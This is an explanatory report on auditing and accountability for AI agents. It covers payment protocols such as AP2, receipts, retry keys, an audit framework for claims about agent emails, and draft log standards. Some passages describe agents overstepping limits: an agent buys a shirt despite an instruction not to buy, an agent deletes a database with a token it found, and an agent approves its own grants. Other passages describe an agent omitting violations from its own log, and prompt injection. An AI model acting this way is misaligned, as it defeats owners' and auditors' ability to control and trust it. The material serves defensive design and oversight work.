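*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from an outside service's failures, rather than from their own mistakes. It ran each of 12 tasks in pairs, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation was lost. Two small models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the tasks they could complete normally. When the software retried after an error, it duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials, for example by charging for a subscription twice.

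Newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21.5% of the tasks they could normally complete. The researchers then gave every request an identifier and made every service ignore requests it had already carried out. Recovery rose to 97.2%, compared with 33.2% when only some services did this. Such identifiers can't repair a job that stopped halfway. In four tasks where the fault interrupted a change with several parts, retrying never succeeded, while checking the service's state before retrying succeeded in 25.9% of cases.

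The test covered only 12 tasks and used simulated services, so the exact rates may not carry over to real companies. But the large improvement came from changing the services while keeping the same models. A shop that lets an agent place orders should therefore ask its suppliers whether they recognise repeated requests.

### Effects that need a correction

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes according to how far someone can undo them:

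| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | The agent reads the stock list |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has acted on | The agent edits a private draft |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | The agent books a courier, who charges 5 euros to cancel |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent removes an employee's access to the shop's bank account |
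| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | The agent emails the customer list to a reseller |

They gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use and classed 115 of them (21.5%) as irreversible. That is far higher than Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions can't be reversed, but Anthropic counted actions, not tools, and an agent that has a tool for sending messages may spend nearly all its time reading files. The labels are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with only 75 and put 67 in a more serious class.

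An action's class can change when the service changes. Before April 2026, a customer whose agent deleted a Railway database through the API needed Railway's help to get it back. Since Railway added the 48-hour delay, the customer can undo the same request without help.

Such a delay cannot help once someone outside the shop has acted on the error. If the shop decides not to honour the six half-price sales, it has to write to the customers and refund them. If the agent also sent the halved prices to the reseller, the shop has to send a corrected list and ask the reseller to confirm that it is using the new prices.

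Disclosed data is the hardest to correct. If the agent sent out a password, the shop can change it, which makes the emailed copy useless. If it sent the customer list, the shop can tell the customers what happened and ask the reseller to delete the file, but it can't make anyone forget what they read.

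## Payments by agents, and receipts for delivery and use

Unlike the leak of a customer list, a payment can be reversed by a bank or card network. Someone first has to establish what the buyer authorised and what the seller offered. When a person clicks "buy" on a shop's website, the click is evidence of what she wanted, but that evidence is missing when an agent buys something in her absence.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that replaces the buyer's click with signed records. Its designers consider it infeasible to prevent *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a product description. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary software with no language model to do all the checking.

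### One purchase and its seven signed records

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is based on *mandates*, which are signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. An *open* mandate contains only limits, and a *closed* mandate applies to one particular purchase.

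AP2's documentation uses the example of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The user lets the agent spend up to $200 at one named shop, and then leaves:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of these sneakers and an open payment mandate with the $200 limit. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen run by ordinary software, shows both to the user, and she confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and both expire after an hour.
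2. The agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it. The cart lists one pair at $199, with standard shipping and 30-day returns.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed cart.
4. The user's digital wallet checks the payment mandates against the limits and releases a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the cart and the limits and asks its payment processor to charge the card.
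5. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt with the order number.

Each of the seven records helps settle a different dispute:

| Record | Who signs it | Dispute it helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The user, or the agent's provider on her behalf | Whether she let an agent buy these sneakers |
| Open payment mandate | The user, or the agent's provider on her behalf | Whether she set a limit of $200 |
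| Cart | The merchant | What the merchant offered, at what price and with what right of return |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | Whether the agent ordered this cart or another one |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | How much the agent agreed to pay, to whom and with which card |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | Whether the payment went through |
| Checkout receipt | The merchant | Whether the merchant accepted the order |

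If the user stays to approve the finished cart herself, she approves the closed mandates directly and the open ones aren't needed.

Suppose the merchant later claims that the price was $219. The cart it signed lists a price of $199, and both closed mandates contain the hash of that cart, so a cart with the higher price wouldn't match them. A new cart at $219 would also exceed the $200 limit. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a related standard for the rest of the shopping process. It requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's full signed offer, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature.

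The parties also have to read the limit in the same units. AP2 defines it in cents, so $200 appears as 20,000 in the sneaker example. But a shorter example in the same documentation has a maximum of 100.50. Software that read this as cents would reject any payment over a dollar.

The signature on the user's limits is weaker evidence than it looks. AP2 allows the trusted surface to sign with a key that belongs to the user, or the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key once the user has agreed, as in the sneaker example. In that case, if the user later denies approving the purchase, the provider's signature proves only that the provider recorded an approval. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key out of the agent's reach, but the merchant has to trust that it has done so. AP2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles, so a company could be vouching for itself.

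AP2, which is meant to work with cards, bank transfers and digital currencies, supplies evidence for disputes but doesn't decide them. Its designers expect a body such as a card network to compare the signed mandate with the complaint. Mastercard, itself a card network, developed a separate scheme with Google called Verifiable Intent. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, an unofficial site, reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, received both schemes in 2026. According to another unofficial site, agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, a FIDO working group chaired by Mastercard and Visa is developing common standards from the two.

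Most buyers probably don't have such records yet. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. But as of 28 July 2026, a tracker kept by the software vendor Lumar listed no verified case of an outside company using AP2 in a live service.

### A valid token and an instruction not to buy

The Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 and tells it not to buy one. The agent orders a shirt anyway. The retailer's record shows an order through the user's account, the agent provider's record contains the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records are accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

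The agent can place the order because it has an *access token*, a piece of data that lets an application use someone's account. The user may have approved this token, which permits checkout, weeks earlier when she connected the agent to the shop. The retailer's software accepts the order because the token is valid. It doesn't receive the instruction not to buy, which stays in the agent provider's system.

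Luitel sets five conditions for holding someone to account in such a case. AP2 meets them to different degrees:

| Condition | For the shirt | In AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| A verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task | The agent's provider signs a record that identifies all three | The open mandates contain the agent's key and the approved limits |
| Limits for this task | Search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, pass no buying power to another agent | Item, merchant, amount and date |
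| A link across the whole transaction | The same task reference appears in every company's records | The closed mandates contain the cart's hash, and the receipts contain the mandates' hashes |
| A check before each action | The retailer compares the order with the limits and refuses it | The wallet, the merchant and the processor check before the payment |
| Records that reveal later changes | Each company keeps its own | Signatures and hashes |

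Luitel says AP2 meets some of the requirements, but objects that it doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. Retention and retrieval are outside the specification's stated scope.

AP2 addresses the shirt case by requiring a merchant to receive a suitable checkout mandate before it completes an agent's order. The user never approved a purchase, so the agent would have no mandate to present, and the merchant would have to refuse the order even though the token was valid. If the agent had misread "find" as "find and buy", it would have had to show the user a mandate for a purchase, and she could have declined. But she might have approved it without reading it closely, since people often approve bad actions when answering permission prompts.

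This protection works only if the merchant requires a mandate rather than accepting the access token alone. A merchant that doesn't support mandates can return an error, and AP2 then allows the purchase to continue through an ordinary checkout. That checkout is meant for a person, but AP2 can't stop an agent from using it with the user's stored login.

The mandate also doesn't preserve the user's own words. If she asks for "the same sneakers as last year" and the agent picks the wrong model, the mandate will list the wrong model, and her approval will count against her. Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request so that an investigator can compare it with the limits the agent derived from it. The AP2 specification doesn't cover how an agent works out its task.

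US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on agent identity, but its first effort covers agents inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources.

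### From "sent" to "applied"

AP2's receipts let the user prove that she paid for the sneakers and that the merchant accepted the order. The receipts have no field for delivery, so she can't use them to show whether the sneakers were shipped or arrived.

Emails raise the same problem. When the shop's agent sends the reseller a new price list, a record may confirm any of five stages:

| Stage | Who can confirm it | What may still go wrong |
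|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent's email tool | The message never leaves the shop |
| Accepted by a server | The mail server that took the message | The server can't pass it on |
| Delivered | The reseller's mail server | Nobody opens the message |
| Opened | The reseller's mail program | The employee doesn't read the list, or doesn't use it |
| Applied | The reseller's shop software | The list itself contained a wrong price |

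The owner cares about the last stage.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explained in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* why the earlier stages can't replace the last one. They considered a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. The disk at A may return wrong data, the software may make a copying mistake, memory may fail briefly, the network may lose or alter part of the file, and either computer may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers.

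Their solution is a check at the end. After computer B writes the file to its disk, it reads the file back, calculates a checksum (a fingerprint, like a hash) and sends the checksum to A. A compares it with the checksum of the original and counts the transfer as complete only if they match. B reads the file back from disk because a checksum of the data as it arrived would miss a mistake made while writing it.

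The paper describes a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that checked data on each hop between *gateways*, the computers that connected its parts. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of the source files of an operating system. Their owners had to compare the files with old printed listings and correct them by hand.

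The same reasoning applies to receipts. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered, but Saltzer and colleagues report that these acknowledgements were never very helpful to applications. A sender wants to know whether the receiving computer acted on the message, and only the program that was supposed to act can report whether it did.

Suppose the reseller's software imports 37 of the 40 prices and skips the other three because they have a comma instead of a decimal point. The reseller's mail server can still confirm that the email arrived, the file's hash still matches the shop's original, and an employee can truthfully say she opened the file. The owner will find out about the three missing prices only if the reseller's software reads all 40 back from its live catalogue and returns them for comparison.

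Saltzer and colleagues, quoted in course notes from the University of Texas at Austin (2025), call their argument a guideline and warn that designers must identify the end points carefully. For the price list, the end point is the catalogue that customers buy from, not the reseller's mailbox or a test copy of its site. The earlier receipts still save time. If a mail server rejects the message within seconds, the agent can correct the address at once instead of waiting a day for a confirmation.

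### The limits of a "displayed" notice

Many people call the notice for the fourth stage a read receipt. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the internet standard for these notices, defines "displayed" to mean that a mail program has shown the message to someone reading the recipient's mailbox, with no guarantee that anyone has read or understood it.

A missing notice is equally poor evidence that nobody has opened the message. The recipient's program can ignore the request, and the standard recommends not sending notices by default, to protect the recipient's privacy. A notice can also get lost. A mail program is allowed to send only one notice per recipient, so if the reseller's software sorts the message automatically and reports it as "processed", no "displayed" notice will follow when an employee opens it.

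Hansen and Melnikov also warn that people forge these notices as easily as ordinary email. If the agent treats every notice as genuine, anyone who knows the reseller's address could get it to treat the list as opened by the reseller. A company that needs dependable confirmation has to get it from the reseller's shop software, preferably with a signature.

### When no receipt arrives

Suppose the shop's agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for 480 euros. The bank receives the request and pays, but the connection fails before the bank's reply reaches the agent. To the agent, this looks the same as a request that never reached the bank. If it sends the request again, the shop may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing.

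The solution is a *unique request key*, an identifier like those in the *UndoBench* experiment, which the agent sends with the payment and repeats if it has to try again:

| Time | What happens | Without a key | With the key "invoice-2291" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The bank receives the request | Pays 480 euros | Pays 480 euros and stores the key with the result |
| 10:00 | The bank's reply gets lost | The agent has no receipt | The agent has no receipt |
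| 10:01 | The agent sends the request again | Pays another 480 euros | Finds the key, pays nothing and returns the first receipt |
| | Total paid | 960 euros | 480 euros |

If the first request had never arrived, the bank would have found no record of the key at 10:01 and paid then. With the key, the shop pays 480 euros in either case, so the agent doesn't need to know whether the first request arrived.

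The key prevents duplicate payments only if both the bank and the agent handle it properly. The bank has to store the key and make the payment as a single step, since a crash in between could leave one without the other. It also has to keep the key for as long as the agent might retry, and refuse a request that has the same key but a different amount. The agent must reuse the key when it retries a payment and use a new one for each new payment. If the key comes from the invoice number, an agent that has lost its record of the first attempt will still send the same key, but two instalments on one invoice would need different keys.

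The bank has to detect repeated requests because the network can't. Saltzer and colleagues point out that when an application repeats a request, the network handles the two as different messages and has no basis for stopping either. Only the application has the information needed to identify them as the same request.

AP2 also protects against double payment by restricting what the agent can sign. Once the agent has signed a closed mandate, it may not sign an overlapping one until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. If no receipt arrives, it may not try again. Ordinary software in the agent's system has to enforce this rule and keep the receipts where the language model can't alter them. The rule matters because the cart's hash doesn't work as a request key if the merchant issues a new cart, even one with the same sneakers at the same price. Wallets, card networks and payment processors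 may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

Many services have no request keys. With these services, the agent should first look for the payment in the bank's list of transactions. If the payment isn't there, it may still be on its way, so the agent should wait and look again, then leave the decision to a person. A duplicate payment of 480 euros usually causes more trouble than a short delay.

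Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. If the reseller applies a list of 40 final prices twice, the result is the same as applying it once. But if the agent had asked it to raise every price by 5%, a second request would bring the total increase to 10.25%.

Until a receipt arrives, the agent should report the last stage it has confirmed, for example, "The reseller's mail server accepted the list at 14:32. The reseller has not confirmed the new prices." The owner then knows she may have to phone the reseller.

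### Who has to hear about a mistake

A record of use has another purpose when an output turns out to be wrong. Suppose the shop sent Monday's price list to five resellers, and on Friday the owner finds that three of the prices were wrong:

| Reseller | Recorded use of Monday's list | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Applied it and made 12 sales at wrong prices | Sends a correction and asks A to contact the 12 customers |
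| B | Applied it but sold none of the three products | Sends a correction |
| C | Deleted it without using it | Nothing |
| D | Passed it on to two branches | Sends a correction and asks what each branch did with it |
| E | No record | Contacts E as if it had used the list |

With delivery receipts alone, the owner would know that all five had received the list. She wouldn't know about the branches or the 12 customers, and she would bother C for nothing.

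Hospitals need the same information about donated blood. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2005/61/EC* (2005) requires countries to make every unit traceable from the donor to its final destination and back. Hospitals must record each unit they receive and whether they transfused, discarded or returned it.

These rules require more than delivery. Whoever issues a unit of blood for transfusion must have a procedure to verify that the intended patient received it or, if not, what happened to it. The hospital can then find out who received blood from a donor later found to have an infection. If a patient has a serious reaction, staff can trace the unit back and find other blood from the same donation. The directive requires them to report what they did about any other affected units, and the authorities must share information so that hospitals withdraw and discard defective blood.

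Two features of these rules would suit important work by agents. The duty applies to every unit from the start, because people often can't reconstruct what happened to a unit after a fault is found. The party that issued the unit is also responsible for finding out what happened to it. In the price list example, the shop should ask reseller E on Tuesday what E did with the list, so that the shop doesn't reach Friday without knowing.

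A unit of blood ends up in one place, but a reseller can copy a price list any number of times, so the trail ends as soon as somebody passes the list on without keeping a record. Each copy would at least need the same identifier, such as the list's hash, so that a branch can tell whether it has Monday's version. Other agents count as users too, so if the shop's purchasing agent planned the next order from Monday's prices, the owner has to check that order as well.

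The directive also requires hospitals to keep the data for at least 30 years, but a shop could reasonably delete its records once customers can no longer claim a refund. The owner doesn't need the names of reseller A's customers either, since A can write to the 12 buyers itself and confirm when it has refunded them.

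## One claim about an agent's emails, tested against five sets of records

Receipts can show what happened to one payment or one price list. Companies also make claims about everything their agents do, and a customer or an auditor may later want to check one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a teaching example, with a case and records that Zhao constructed without running an agent. In the example, a firm's agent reads the documents on one legal matter, summarises them and emails some of them to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

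The case builds on an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, imagine an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. They list five requirements for judging such an action afterwards:

| Requirement | Auditor's question | How a log can fall short |
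|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent queried a database, but not the query or the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The policy requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that made the request, but not the agent that assigned the task |
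| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could have changed it without leaving a trace |

A log without a field for approvals can't show whether any email was approved, however many emails it lists. Nian and colleagues call the policy undecidable in that case. Zhao extends this idea from a single action to a claim about a whole month of emails.

### What the firm has to specify

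"A person approves every external email" sounds precise, but an auditor couldn't check it. The firm hasn't defined approval, given any dates or named the records that would settle the question. Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict. For the firm, they are:

| Element | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email |
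| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | The conditions for each of the three verdicts below |

A *grant* is a permission issued by an authorization server, separate software that controls what the agent may do. Every external email must pass through a server called the mail gateway, which computes the hash of each attachment it delivers. The firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log, so the team that runs the agent supplies only the agent's own log.

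Zhao borrowed this approach from accounting. Before accountants agree to check a company's statement, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. If the firm could choose the criteria after seeing the records, it might decide that a click in a chat window counts as approval.

The new claim is narrower than the original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. An agent could paste a confidential document into the text of an email, or attach an approved document and write something damaging above it, without violating P-7. Support for the March claim wouldn't show that a person approves every external email, so a customer should compare the audited claim with the advertised one.

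### The three verdicts

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim:

- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation by the agent within the scope of the claim. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued that grant.
- *Supported* means that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied.
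- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Zhao then applies these verdicts to five states of the evidence, labelled A to E.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and an email tool with no limit on recipients. The auditor can conclude that the agent is able to email anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. But a configuration doesn't record any emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

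In State B, the auditor has three matching records of an email sent on 4 March:

| Time | Writer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Authorization server | A user named Alvarez approved grant g-5531 for this recipient and attachment |
| 10:02:14 | Agent | Sent the email under grant g-5531 |
| 10:02:15 | Mail gateway | Delivered the email to this recipient, with a matching attachment hash |

This email complied with P-7. To support the claim about March, the auditor would need the same match for every other email in scope. The records also don't show whether Alvarez read the document before approving it.

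State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under Alvarez's account, but no grant is listed there. The gateway delivered the email, and the authorization server's complete log has no grant that covers it. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the claim about March.

The firm can't rely on the chat window's confirmation that Alvarez approved the email, because the agent's own interface wrote it and the agent is under audit. The authorization server keeps its record of the grant outside the agent's control. Kasselman (2026), a draft internet standard for agents' permissions, makes the same distinction, stating that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Alvarez may still have wanted the agent to send the email, but the verdict concerns only whether the email met P-7.

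In State D, the agent's log names no grant for another email and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The lost log may have recorded an approved grant, so the verdict for this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

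Later analysis can fill some gaps in the records, but it can't show that somebody approved an email. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in agents' writing, so that an auditor with the key can tell which of several agents wrote each part. It attributed about 82–87% of the text correctly, so it might help identify who wrote an email.

In State E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict for this email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

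In States C and E, the gateway delivered an email for which the server has no grant. The agent's log includes the email in State C but omits it in State E, so an agent can change the verdict from "contradicted" to "undecidable" by leaving its violations out of its log. Zhao asks, but doesn't answer, who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information. A customer shouldn't treat "undecidable" as a partial pass, and should ask the firm to fix the gap in its records. In State E, the firm could have the gateway record which program sent each email.

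### Why the same records need the same verdict

Zhao also proves that some evidence can never support a claim, however carefully an auditor reads it. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write the agent's log. They may leave out an action, but they never record one that the agent didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them. The agent and its team can't alter or forge these records.
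- If the authorization server records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose the auditor has nothing but the agent's log, and March could have gone in either of these ways:

| | Emails the agent sent | Agent's log | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
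| History 1 | *a* and *b*, both with grants | *a*, *b* | True |
| History 2 | *a* and *b* with grants, *c* without one | *a*, *b* | False |

The auditor sees the same two entries in both histories, so the rule has to return the same verdict for both. A sound rule has to return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in History 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in History 1. This is Zhao's lemma, which applies whenever two possible histories leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them. A better auditor or a more powerful AI model wouldn't help, because the records are identical.

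An auditor can tell the two histories apart using records from a *second writer*, a party or system outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. The gateway's log would list *a* and *b* in History 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* in History 2. If the gateway also identifies the agent as the sender of *c*, and a complete grant log has no grant for *c*, the auditor can return "contradicted" in History 2.

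### Three conditions for supporting the claim

Zhao derives three conditions from the lemma. They are necessary for support, but meeting them doesn't guarantee it.

The evidence must cover every email the agent sends. Suppose the agent could send an unapproved email without changing any independent record. If it also left that email out of its own log, the records would be identical to those in a case where the claim is true, so a sound rule could never return "supported". The firm can meet this condition with a gateway that every email has to pass through. It should compare the gateway's log with the agent's in both directions, because an email that appears only in the gateway's log may be one the agent failed to record, and an email that appears only in the agent's log may never have left the firm.

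The approval must also cover the action's exact *arguments*, the details that determine its effect. For P-7, these are the recipient and the attachment. If the authorization server recorded only that Alvarez had allowed the agent to "send an email", the record would look the same whether Alvarez had approved sending it to the outside lawyer or to a journalist. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), a draft by an author at a software company, proposes one way to tie permission to these details. A signed record would contain a hash of the request that the system authorized, and a later record would contain a hash of the request it sent. The auditor could then check that the two match.

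The third condition is that the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity. The agent submits the same two entries in Histories 1 and 2, so its signatures and hash chain are the same in both. If an outside party held a *log anchor*, the fingerprint and length of the log at a given moment, that would be the same too. The auditor therefore can't use any of these to tell the two histories apart.

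### One exception and the other 399 emails

Suppose the gateway's log lists 400 emails in scope for March. If the records show that the agent sent one of them without a grant, the claim is false, even if some of the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match all 400 emails with valid grants and confirm that no emails in scope are missing from the log.

Checking a sample wouldn't be enough. If one of the 400 emails had no grant, a random sample of 50 would miss it 87.5% of the time. Software can quickly compare all 400 with the grant log. Ruling out a 401st email is harder because it depends on how the firm built its network, which the auditor can't establish from the log.

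The verdict also doesn't distinguish a firm with one unapproved email from a firm with 400, since both firms' claims would be contradicted. Zhao leaves out *materiality*, the accountants' judgment of whether an error is large enough to matter. An auditor could make the verdict more useful by reporting the number of violations and what the emails disclosed.

### If the log contains invented entries

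The assumption that nobody invents log entries is doubtful. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. Software can also falsify them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness omit replies from 14 records and add invented sentences to 14 others, and the harness's own hash chain verified all 28.

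Suppose an employee leaks a document through the email account that the agent also uses, then adds a false entry to the agent's log naming the agent as the sender. The gateway shows a real delivery and the server has no grant, so an auditor who trusted the log entry would return "contradicted", although the agent had sent nothing. A gateway that identifies the sending program would prevent this mistake, because the auditor would not need the agent's log to establish who sent the email.

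If the records could contain invented entries, more histories could explain them, and every history that could explain them before still can. A claim is therefore no easier to support, and the three conditions still apply.

### If the agent can avoid the gateway or approve itself

The gateway's log can support the claim only if the agent has no other way to send email. If the agent can open a webmail site in a browser and attach a document there, the log may include everything that passes through the gateway and still miss that email. Even then, a violation recorded in the log would contradict the claim.

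The firm could block the agent's other routes to the internet. It could also limit the claim to emails that pass through the gateway, as long as it told customers about the limit. The March claim covers only emails, so even with webmail blocked, it wouldn't cover an agent disclosing the document by uploading it to a file-sharing site.

The assumption about signed-in accounts can also fail. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found an access token on the user's computer. If the firm's agent could use Alvarez's signed-in browser, it might approve its own grants, and the server would record the approvals as Alvarez's. All the logs would match, so the auditor could wrongly return "supported". Asking for approval on a separate device, such as Alvarez's phone, would make it harder for the agent to approve its own grants.

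The gateway and the authorization server are also independent only of the agent's team, not of the firm, whose managers could order both departments to alter their logs. This arrangement therefore protects much better against a faulty agent or a careless team than against a dishonest company. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record, and whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain it. The firm doesn't control the recipients' mail servers, so records from those servers could provide a further check.

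### Signed logs, single approvals and blocking

Signing a log protects its integrity but doesn't ensure that it is complete, so a signed log isn't enough, though some companies may argue otherwise. Signing is the highest of the four grades of protection that Nian and colleagues describe, after none, append-only and hash-chained. Zhao suggests asking vendors that advertise "tamper-proof logs" which record the agent does not write. Following Article 12 of the EU AI Act isn't enough either, because it requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't identify the records that would settle a particular claim.

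Others may argue that a person should approve every email individually. Zhao replies that constant requests may encourage automation bias, and that an auditor can also check a grant for a defined batch. The first point has some support: participants in the simulated workday described earlier often approved overreaching actions when asked about them one at a time. But nobody has shown that people would read a list of 20 attachments more carefully than they read single requests. P-7 does at least limit what a batch grant can cover, because the grant must specify the recipient and the hash of each document. The agent must finish the documents before it asks for approval, because any later edit would change the hash.

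Stopping an unapproved email is better than finding it in an audit. Zhao recommends that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything, which would have stopped the email to the press address. Such checks can be fast. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The firm would still need the audit to confirm that the check ran on every email and that nobody overrode it.

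### How researchers could test the method

Zhao's proofs show what follows from the assumptions, but nobody has tested the method on real records. Nian and colleagues haven't fully audited a working system either, and their evidence comes from tools they developed themselves.

Zhao proposes a test that starts with a complete set of records containing known violations. Researchers would delete some fields, some entries or the whole independent log, and re-sign the shortened agent log so that it still passed verification. They would then time each check and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they correctly answered "undecidable", and how often they reported a violation the records didn't establish.

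## Signed logs, and an experiment on who can check them

In Zhao's example, an auditor can compare the agent's log with the mail gateway's because both identify the same emails. Real agent products write their logs in different formats, which makes such comparisons harder. Several people have proposed common formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet.

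Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit. A draft expires after six months unless somebody updates it, and readers should cite it only as work in progress. Each draft described here is the proposal of one or two people and may still change, even if a vendor claims to follow it.

### A payment record and the key that signs it

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format with 12 required fields in every record. The current version dates from August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif's example is an agent that pays 500 pounds, which takes six records: the start of the session, a request to check the payment against sanctions lists, the reply, the decision to pay, the payment and the end of the session. The payment record looks like this, with long identifiers shortened:

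| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | …0005 | Identifies this record |
| Timestamp | 29 March 2026, 14:00:00.320 | When the event happened |
| Agent ID and version | payment-bot, 2.1.0 | Which agent acted |
| Session ID | sess-29mar-… | Which job it belonged to |
| Action type | tool_call | The agent called a tool |
| Action detail | payment_transfer, hash d4735e3a… | The tool, and a hash of the details sent to it |
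| Outcome | success | The payment went through |
| Trust level | L2 | How well others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| Record phase | post_execution | Written after the payment |
| Parent record ID | …0004 | The record before this one |
| Previous hash | e7f6c011… | The hash of that whole record |
| Recording component (optional) | enforcement gateway | Who wrote this record |

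A gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the payment service, writes the records. Sharif allows agents to write their own records at the two lowest trust levels, and recommends but does not require that an independent component write them from L2 upward.

The previous hash links each record to the one before it, forming a hash chain. Signatures are optional, and none of the six sample records has one, so anyone who can edit this log could change a record and recalculate all the later hashes. The draft is also inconsistent about who should hold the signing key. Under one section, an independent gateway should sign with its own key, but the signing procedure uses the agent's private key. If the agent's own system holds the key, whoever controls that system can sign a false record.

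Sharif added the record phase because a log written after a payment can't prove that anyone checked the payment first. For systems that count as high-risk under EU law, the gateway must write one record before any action that moves money and another after it. But the phase is only the writer's own statement. The sample record of the sanctions check is marked as written before the check ran, yet it contains the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. An auditor who needs proof of the order would want a timestamp from an outside service, which is another optional field.

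The payment record also doesn't show who received the money. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids storing raw inputs and outputs, so the record has only a hash of the payment details. The auditor can't work out the recipient from the log alone, but if she obtains the original payment request from elsewhere, she can hash it and see whether it matches.

### Verdicts that a third party can recompute

Msebenzi (2026), in _The evidence.* Family_, makes signatures compulsory. The draft expires on 29 January 2027. It aims to let anyone check a log using only the log and the operator's published key, with no access to the operator's systems. Each record contains its position in the sequence, the hash of the record before it, a hash that identifies the requested action, and a signature. The verifier recalculates all of these and returns one of three verdicts:

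- *Valid* means that every check passed.
- *Invalid* means that the verifier obtained the key and the record failed against it, for example because the signature doesn't match.
- *Unverifiable* means that the verifier couldn't complete the check, for example because the key is unavailable or a record is missing from the middle of the sequence.

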